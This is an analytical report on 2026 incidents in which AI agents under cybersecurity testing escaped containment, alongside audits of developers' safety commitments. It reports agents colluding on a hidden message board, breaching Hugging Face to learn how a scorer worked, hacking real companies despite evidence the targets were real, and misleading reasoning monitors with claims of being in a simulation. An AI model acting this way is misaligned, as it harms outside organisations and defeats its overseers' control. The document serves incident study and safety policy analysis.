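OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Between July 11 and 13, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that its own customers' data was not affected.

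OpenAI had lowered some protections for these tests, left others out, and relied on one that failed:

| Protection | State during the tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | Reduced | To measure its full ability |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking | Off | To measure its full ability |
| Customer-version instructions to stay within bounds, and automatic review of risky actions | Not used | OpenAI had not extended them to all internal tests |
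| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Not running | OpenAI had concentrated it on other work |
| Isolation from the internet | In place, but the agents got around it | Software flaws unknown to OpenAI |

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) listed the absence of those safeguards among the causes.

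### Why a capability test needs fewer refusals

Reducing refusals was reasonable because when a model refuses to attack a test program, its developer can't tell whether it could have done so. A criminal who later found a way around the refusals would have the model's full ability, and a developer who underestimates that ability may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic also removes its filters for such tests and describes this as standard practice.

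But with the refusals reduced and the filters off, more depends on isolation and monitoring. Suppose that isolation fails in one run out of 10,000, and that a developer makes 20,000 runs. (The failure rate is invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).) The chance of at least one escape is

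$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

If a separate monitoring system stopped 99 out of 100 escapes, the chance of one getting through would fall to about 2 percent. The real risk was harder to estimate because the agents shared what they found, so one escape made others more likely.

The need to measure a model's full ability explains the missing filters much better than the missing monitoring. A monitor can let a model use its full ability on the assigned task and intervene only if the model leaves the test environment. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not monitor these tests.

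OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) roughly estimates that monitoring requires 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is a serious expense given OpenAI's computing bills, but monitoring only its hacking tests would have cost much less.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received an alert in June.

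The customer-version instructions might also have helped. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. OpenAI could probably have kept some of this protection without spoiling the measurement, because a model told to stay inside the test can still show its skill at the task.

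### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The knowledge does not reach the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious activity, which staff trace to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
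| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI opens a security incident, shuts the service down and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
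| July 19 | Another security alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach | It informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |

The alert on June 27 is the clearest example of an overruled safeguard. The security tool worked, and the staff on duty correctly identified the source, including the agents' message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI hasn't given their reasons. They may have mistaken the activity for the kind of hacking the test was meant to produce, which is hard to tell from a real break-in. But the activity was in OpenAI's own research network, which the agents were not supposed to explore. Stopping the test would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results.

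The decision to restart on July 7 was more considered, and in some ways worse. By then OpenAI had found a serious compromise of its own systems. Its staff blocked the flaw, removed exposed passwords and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Those steps would have been sensible for an ordinary security fault, but OpenAI then put the same kind of agent back into the same kind of test, and it was on the internet again by July 8. OpenAI later wrote that it had not yet understood what the earlier events implied about containing its models.

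This was partly because different people had different parts of the evidence. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May also knew about the internet access. The on-call staff knew about the message board by June 27. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 incident did not know about the board or the significance of the messages. Boeing's chief engineer gave a similar account of MCAS. In both cases, a competent organization failed to combine what its employees knew.

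OpenAI's two accounts, both published on August 26, differ slightly on how much it should have done. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it wrote that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the difference important. "Should have" is the right wording for the events of July 5. It is harder to judge what the team in May should have done, because OpenAI hasn't published what that team wrote or whom it told.

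Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later, and that it did not publish the instructions it had given them. Without those instructions, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had clearly told the agents where to stop, which would have been one of the easiest safeguards to put in place. The Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, so more of the internal record may become public.

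### What METR and Redwood Research concluded about causes

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

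The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. They could not exploit the flaw they had been assigned, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

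The prototype's persistence made this worse. According to OpenAI's analysis, training had sometimes rewarded the prototype for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

OpenAI's figures support the explanation about impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI couldn't remove every unsolved task, because a test of maximum ability needs tasks that no model has solved yet. It could have given agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed broken, and it is now training its models to report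 such tasks.

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood kept the investigation from covering two important subjects, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what the two organizations published, but they took no payment apart from free use of its models for their experiments, so their findings are good evidence about why the agents misbehaved. The account of the warnings and who received them comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

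### Anthropic's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and examined 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published a week later, disclosed that versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had made contact with by then had not noticed the access.

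Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, so they did not need to break out of anything to get online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments, and a configuration error that neither company had noticed.

Anthropic switched off the usual filters to measure what the models could do, but kept their safety training. It also gave the models internet access by mistake. The company wrote that testing without the filters is safe only if the environment is properly contained, but it had not checked that this one was.

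An easy way to check for internet access would have been to try opening an outside website from inside the test environment before the first run. Anthropic named several other measures that might have helped, including live monitoring, a more thorough review of the logs, and a prompt that accurately described Claude's internet access. All of these were possible with existing methods. The runs in question each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even checking the logs daily might have caught some of them in progress.

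In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), singling out tests run by other companies. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run. Its staff seem to have seen tests as a way to find dangers and overlooked that the tests themselves could be dangerous.

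On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. This can be defensible because some tests need a live connection, but it leaves monitoring as almost the only way to stop unauthorized actions.

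### The case Anthropic missed

Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to search for relevant records, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about six months.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In its September report, the company said it had found no other case as serious as the four it already knew of. Using Claude to check Claude's conduct is a weakness, but 9.2 million records are too many for a human team to read. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and records.

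In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought this explanation was too generous. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

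In the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually kept going. Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, which continued to take harmful actions even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

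These findings weaken the excuse that the models were simply misinformed. They are also relevant to OpenAI's confidence in monitoring. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation misled them. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning needs another safeguard for when that reasoning is wrong.

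### The same contractor at Meta and Google

Meta also disclosed an incident in August. It said a configuration error by Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

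Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google said the model ended each intrusion after determining that it had reached a real company (Willison (2026)).

One contractor should not take all the blame for the missing safeguards. Hiring a specialist to build a test can add a layer of protection, but only if the laboratory also checks the specialist's work. Otherwise there is still only one layer, now at another company, and if several laboratories use the same contractor, its mistakes can affect them all.

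### The new rules and the delay of Astra

Both companies have since added several of the missing safeguards. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it made changes. It now uses software that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to keep these tests off the internet by default, confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the tasks can be solved, and state plainly what the model may and may not touch. Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own tests. OpenAI requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its staff are expected to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

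On June 27, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, a sufficiently serious alert would stop a test unless somebody could show that the test was harmless. The rule will interrupt some legitimate work, which is presumably why OpenAI had not adopted one like it before the breach.

OpenAI also slowed development of its next major model, Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety framework required stronger protections at that level, so the company paused internal work that lacked them (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

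This is some of the best evidence for the argument from developer competence. OpenAI had written a rule in advance, found that a valuable product might trigger it, and accepted a delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped a comparable commitment to pause, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals continued.

The breach makes it harder to know how much effect the rule had. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but acknowledged that the incident had made the work more urgent (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). The two-week pause in training was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety.

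The delay may also have been short. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days later, less than four weeks after the company announced the slowdown. OpenAI had not given a public release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how long it delayed the release.

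OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

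## How often known safeguards are dropped

In most of the cases from Uber's test car to the laboratory tests of 2026, people at the developer knew of the missing safeguard before anything went wrong. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others:

| Case | Absent safeguard | Known beforehand? | Cost of having it | Who decided, and why | How firm the answers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
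| Uber, 2018 | Emergency braking narrowed, Volvo's system disabled, second operator removed | Yes | Nine months' work at most; a second person's pay | Uber's self-driving unit, to avoid false alarms and run more cars | Firm, from a federal investigation, but no individual named |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Sensor comparison missing; alert missing on most aircraft | Yes | Software work and perhaps pilot training | Two managers approved the MCAS redesign, to meet FAA requirements | Firm on what staff knew, disputed on what managers knew |
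| Tay, 2016 | Filter on repeated sentences missing | Abuse yes, this trick apparently not | Probably little | Apparently nobody | Weak; mostly Microsoft's apology |
| Bing, 2022–23 | Safety review skipped in India; turn limit missing at launch | Review yes, turn limit unclear | A delay for the review; about two days for the limit | Unclear | Firm on the skipped review, weak on earlier warnings |
| Facebook, 2020 | Wider limit on the reshare term overruled | Yes | Some engagement | Mark Zuckerberg, to protect engagement | Good; a colleague's written summary |
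| YouTube, 2016 | Limit on troubling recommendations missing | Yes, an employee proposed it | Some viewing; reliable detection software | Executives | Fair; employees' accounts, which YouTube disputes |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Sycophancy test missing; testers' doubts overruled | The risk yes, the fault only vaguely | Perhaps a few days | Unnamed OpenAI staff, because users liked the update | Good; OpenAI's own account |
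| Grok, 2025 | Limits on sexual images disabled or missing; warnings overruled | Yes | Delay of a popular feature | Managers at X and xAI, apparently to attract users | Firm on the missing limits; anonymous sources on the warnings |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Monitoring missing; an alert overruled | Yes | Extra computing; a paused test | On-call staff and incident leaders | Good; OpenAI's account, partly checked by outsiders |
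| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Isolation from the internet missing | Yes, but Anthropic thought it was in place | A short check | Nobody, after a misunderstanding with a contractor | Good; Anthropic's own account |

Uber, Boeing, Facebook, xAI and OpenAI clearly knew of safeguards that they did not use, and Microsoft clearly knew of the safety review that its Bing team skipped in India. The proof for Uber, Boeing and Facebook includes emails, test results and working practices from before the harm.

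OpenAI may have had more warning than its account suggests. A New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* reports that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the executives ignored them. The emails would be strong evidence if the employees had asked for monitoring of the tests, but weaker if they had raised only a general concern.

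Tay, Bing's missing turn limit, YouTube and the April update to ChatGPT are debatable examples of dropping a known safeguard. The developer may not have foreseen the specific fault or, in YouTube's case, may not have been able to build the safeguard yet.

Anthropic's case is unusual because the company believed the safeguard was in place, so nobody chose to take the risk. It still counts against the claim that competent developers install the safeguards they know about, because the safeguard was missing.

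### Why the cases can't give a rate

All ten cases became known because something went wrong. Thousands of AI products have reached the public without making the news, and nobody has checked how many of them lacked a known safeguard. The sample is therefore subject to a selection effect, the distortion that comes from reporting and studying only failures.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose developers launch 1,000 products and drop a known safeguard in 5 percent of them. Harm follows 20 percent of the launches missing a safeguard and 2 percent of the rest.

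| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped a known safeguard | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Kept its known safeguards | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Someone who studied only the 29 harmful launches would find a dropped safeguard in 10 of them, or about 34 percent. That is nearly seven times the true rate of 5 percent, even though every fact about those launches is correct.

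The size of the exaggeration depends on how well the safeguard works. In terms of odds, meaning launches that dropped a safeguard divided by launches that kept theirs,

$$\underbrace{\frac{10}{19}}_{\text{odds among harmful launches}} = \underbrace{\frac{50}{950}}_{\text{odds among all launches}} \times \underbrace{\frac{20\%}{2\%}}_{\text{how much dropping it raises the risk}}.$$

If safeguards had no effect, the last factor would be 1 and a list of accidents would give the correct share. The more effective safeguards are, the less accurate the share from such a list becomes.

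The same formula can be used to estimate how often developers drop known safeguards from the share of harmful launches that lacked one. Suppose that share is nine out of ten. If dropping a safeguard makes harm ten times as likely, developers drop one in about 47 percent of all launches, but if it makes harm a hundred times as likely, they do so in only 8 percent. Nobody knows the real factor for AI products, so even a perfect list of accidents would leave the rate very uncertain.

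Journalists can add a second distortion, because a company that ignored a warning makes a better story than one that had bad luck. If the press covered all 10 harmful launches with a dropped safeguard but only half of the other 19, the share of reported cases with a dropped safeguard would rise to 51 percent.

Defenders of developers can fairly use this argument against anyone who treats a list of scandals as typical. But in the example, 40 of the 50 developers that dropped a safeguard had no accident, so a list of accidents would include only a fifth of the cases. Such lists therefore exaggerate how common the practice is among launches and also miss most instances of it.

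### What incident databases can tell

Databases of AI incidents are much larger than any list of famous cases, but they have the same bias. The two most prominent, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, take their cases mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A third, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also collects news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases contain only what somebody has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. A developer has no reason to submit a case in which it dropped a safeguard and nothing happened as a result.

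It is also difficult for outsiders to work out why a system failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, sorted incidents by the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical cause of the failure. People outside the company nearly always know the goal and often the technology, but they seldom know the exact cause, so experts have to infer it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable.

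*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a later and larger study of causes, covers 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed a child or created a credible risk of doing so. The researchers assigned each incident one primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. To check these judgments, they measured how often coders agreed on a random sample of 150 incidents.

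Assigning one mechanism to each incident would fit the Tempe crash badly, because several missing safeguards contributed to it. More importantly, identifying the mechanism doesn't establish whether the developer knew about it before launch. Finding that out took a long federal investigation in Uber's case and a congressional one in Boeing's. No team could find it out for 1,331 incidents from press reports.

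The database entry on OpenAI's tests shows why known faults are hard to count. It names the companies and models allegedly involved, gives a timeline, and links to 12 reports. The evidence that employees had warned executives is in one of those reports, so someone counting known faults would have to read the articles behind every entry to find similar evidence. For a minor incident, probably no journalist has asked whether anyone had given a warning.

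Incident databases are more useful for showing what developers could have learned. Once a type of failure is on record, the next company to suffer it can less easily claim it was unexpected. Aviation authorities went further by making incident reports mandatory and publishing the findings. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a root-cause analysis. If regulators publish the reports they receive, researchers may eventually be able to count known faults properly.

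### Audits that cover every company

Auditors can avoid the selection effect by choosing companies first and then checking all of them, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The best opportunities for such audits are promises that many developers made at the same time.

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on 76 percent, and then discussed the rest.

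The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers named in the commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Wang and colleagues give two averages for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower one fits the scores they report for individual companies.

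A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the figures don't show that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. A company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements private. Some points were also too easy to earn, since several companies that didn't make AI-generated images or audio scored full marks for labeling them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not kept the promise.

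The failure rate was 40 percent of a known total, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model. But most of the worst offenders were not the companies with the most capable models, and a framework is only a plan for safeguards.

The frameworks that companies did publish are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, a common way of stopping commercial pressure from overriding safety.

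Low scores against aviation's standards are not surprising, because aviation had decades to develop its practices. Comparing AI companies with each other is more informative. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those provisions was already in some company's framework, so the others can't easily claim that adopting it was impossible. This test is stricter than asking whether a safeguard was standard among peers, though, because it counts a provision even if only one company has it.

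Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document can score worse than a careless one with a long document. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Its draft framework also contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of its hacking ability. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds.

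xAI was not the only company to loosen its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own announcements failed to identify 64 percent of the significant changes clearly, or 30 percent on a more lenient reading. They were also more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. Zhu did much of the coding with an AI model and no second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A company may also remove a commitment because it turned out to be useless, but then it has little reason to keep quiet about it.

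### Audits of products and current practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information on 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, in 45 fields per agent. Eight of the fields cover safety topics such as guardrails, testing and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 percent.

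Developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only three agents had documented testing by outsiders. Nine had no documented guardrails. Developers of business tools disclosed the least and often left customers to set up protections. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, four of the 13 agents that could act most independently came with safety tests of the agent itself. Developers of the others might have relied on tests of the underlying model, which can miss dangers that appear only when the model can use a browser or run programs.

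The researchers didn't test any of the agents, and they distinguished finding no information about a feature from confirming that it was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 27 agents without documented outside testing had gone without it. Publishing good results from outside testing would have been an easy way to advertise an agent, so silence is at least weak evidence that many of the 27 had no such testing.

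The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

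The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. This finding is more reliable than the grades because companies can check it against their own published documents. The grades depended on how each reviewer chose to weigh the evidence, and one reviewer, Stuart Russell, has argued against Pinker and LeCun for years. A panel chosen by LeCun might have given Bs for the same conduct, though it would probably have ranked the companies in a similar order.

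*Silent Updates* (2026) reports that seven of the nine AI providers it examined published quantitative safety results, and six ran substantial new tests for major releases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long. Failing to test at all is therefore no longer the usual problem at the largest laboratories.

None of these audits measures how often developers release products without a known safeguard. They count companies, promises or published facts rather than launches, and they depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. They do rule out the claim that competent developers always adopt the safety measures they know about, because even the best companies made some promises that they showed no public sign of keeping.

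### Two disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a report on its safety tests. It had agreed with the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation later. It published a short model card on April 16, but critics said the card contained too little detail to judge the tests.

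If Google's account is right, the safeguards existed but Google hadn't described them publicly, which is much less serious than skipping the tests. But calling the release experimental is a weak excuse, because Google made the model available to the general public within days. Microsoft had treated its trial of GPT-4 in India similarly. Google had presumably written up its test results for internal use, so publishing a summary at launch would have taken little work or, at worst, delayed the release by three weeks.

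In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's own safety framework called for protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking this framework, which OpenAI disputes. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before releasing the coding model.

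OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

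Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That description makes OpenAI's confidence harder to share, although a long task that a user can supervise isn't the same as independent operation.

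OpenAI did take steps against the hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reports that it delayed full access for software developers, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale, and restricted the riskiest security work to vetted professionals. These limits probably reduced its sales. The cost of the disputed protections is harder to estimate, but clarifying the rule before the launch would have taken only a few sentences. Because OpenAI instead published its interpretation together with the model that benefited from it, outsiders cannot tell whether the clarification was honest or merely convenient.

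The dispute has legal consequences because California's SB 53 law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What caution cost Waymo

Waymo is the best counterexample to Uber. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

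Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the study is peer-reviewed and relies on crash reports that US regulators require companies to file. The figure for serious injuries is less precise than the others because such crashes are rare. The study also covers too few miles to show how often Waymo's cars kill people. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average human driver might well have covered the same distance without one.

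In 2013, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees try a system that drove by itself on highways while they were supposed to watch the road. Cameras inside the cars showed them using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping at highway speed. Google concluded that it couldn't rely on people to take over and abandoned the product, which it might have sold years before its driverless cars were ready. Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020, after more than a decade of work and billions of dollars in spending.

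Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, described those tests to reporters in autumn 2017. Around the same time, Uber was removing the second person from its test cars. Both companies had evidence of automation complacency, and Waymo gave up a product because of it. Unlike Uber, Waymo had a very profitable parent company, which made it easier to wait.

Even Waymo has declined a precaution it could have taken. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. Suspending service for a few hours a day in one city would have cost some fares and required no engineering.

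### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but gave access only to selected customers. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic had not released the model for general access. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could have made it valuable to criminals. By limiting access, Anthropic gave up what its other customers would have paid, a considerable sacrifice because they could easily turn to a rival.

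Anthropic gave up less than it seems, because it kept using Mythos Preview internally. Its staff relied heavily on the model for programming and generating data, often with little supervision. Anthropic could still use it to help develop its next models, and could still sell its older models to everyone else.

The restriction reduced the danger from outsiders much more than the danger that the model would misbehave inside the company. Anthropic considered six ways the model might do this, such as sabotaging safety research or inserting hidden weaknesses into code. It acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to do most of these things, and relied on monitoring and on evidence that the model was unlikely to try. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

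In the same document, Anthropic admitted that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this level of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. It also listed the isolation of its tests as a safeguard, apparently unaware that some tests had been running with an open internet connection since January. Anthropic therefore lacked a safeguard it thought it had, even though it was careful about the release and open about its weaknesses.

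OpenAI's delay of Astra is still good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety. Later restrictions in 2026 are weaker evidence because the government was involved. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies might have restricted these models anyway, but their compliance can't prove that.

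## Why safeguards were dropped, and whether the same causes act on frontier laboratories

When test drivers stopped watching the road, Waymo gave up a product, while Uber removed the second person from its cars. Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable AI models, may behave more like Waymo or more like Uber, depending on what leads developers to drop safeguards and whether those causes also affect the laboratories.

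### Seven causes compared

Seven causes account for most of the missing safeguards, though the evidence is firmer in some cases than in others:

| Cause | Well documented | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is a nuisance every day and the harm is rare | Uber, Facebook | ChatGPT, OpenAI's tests |
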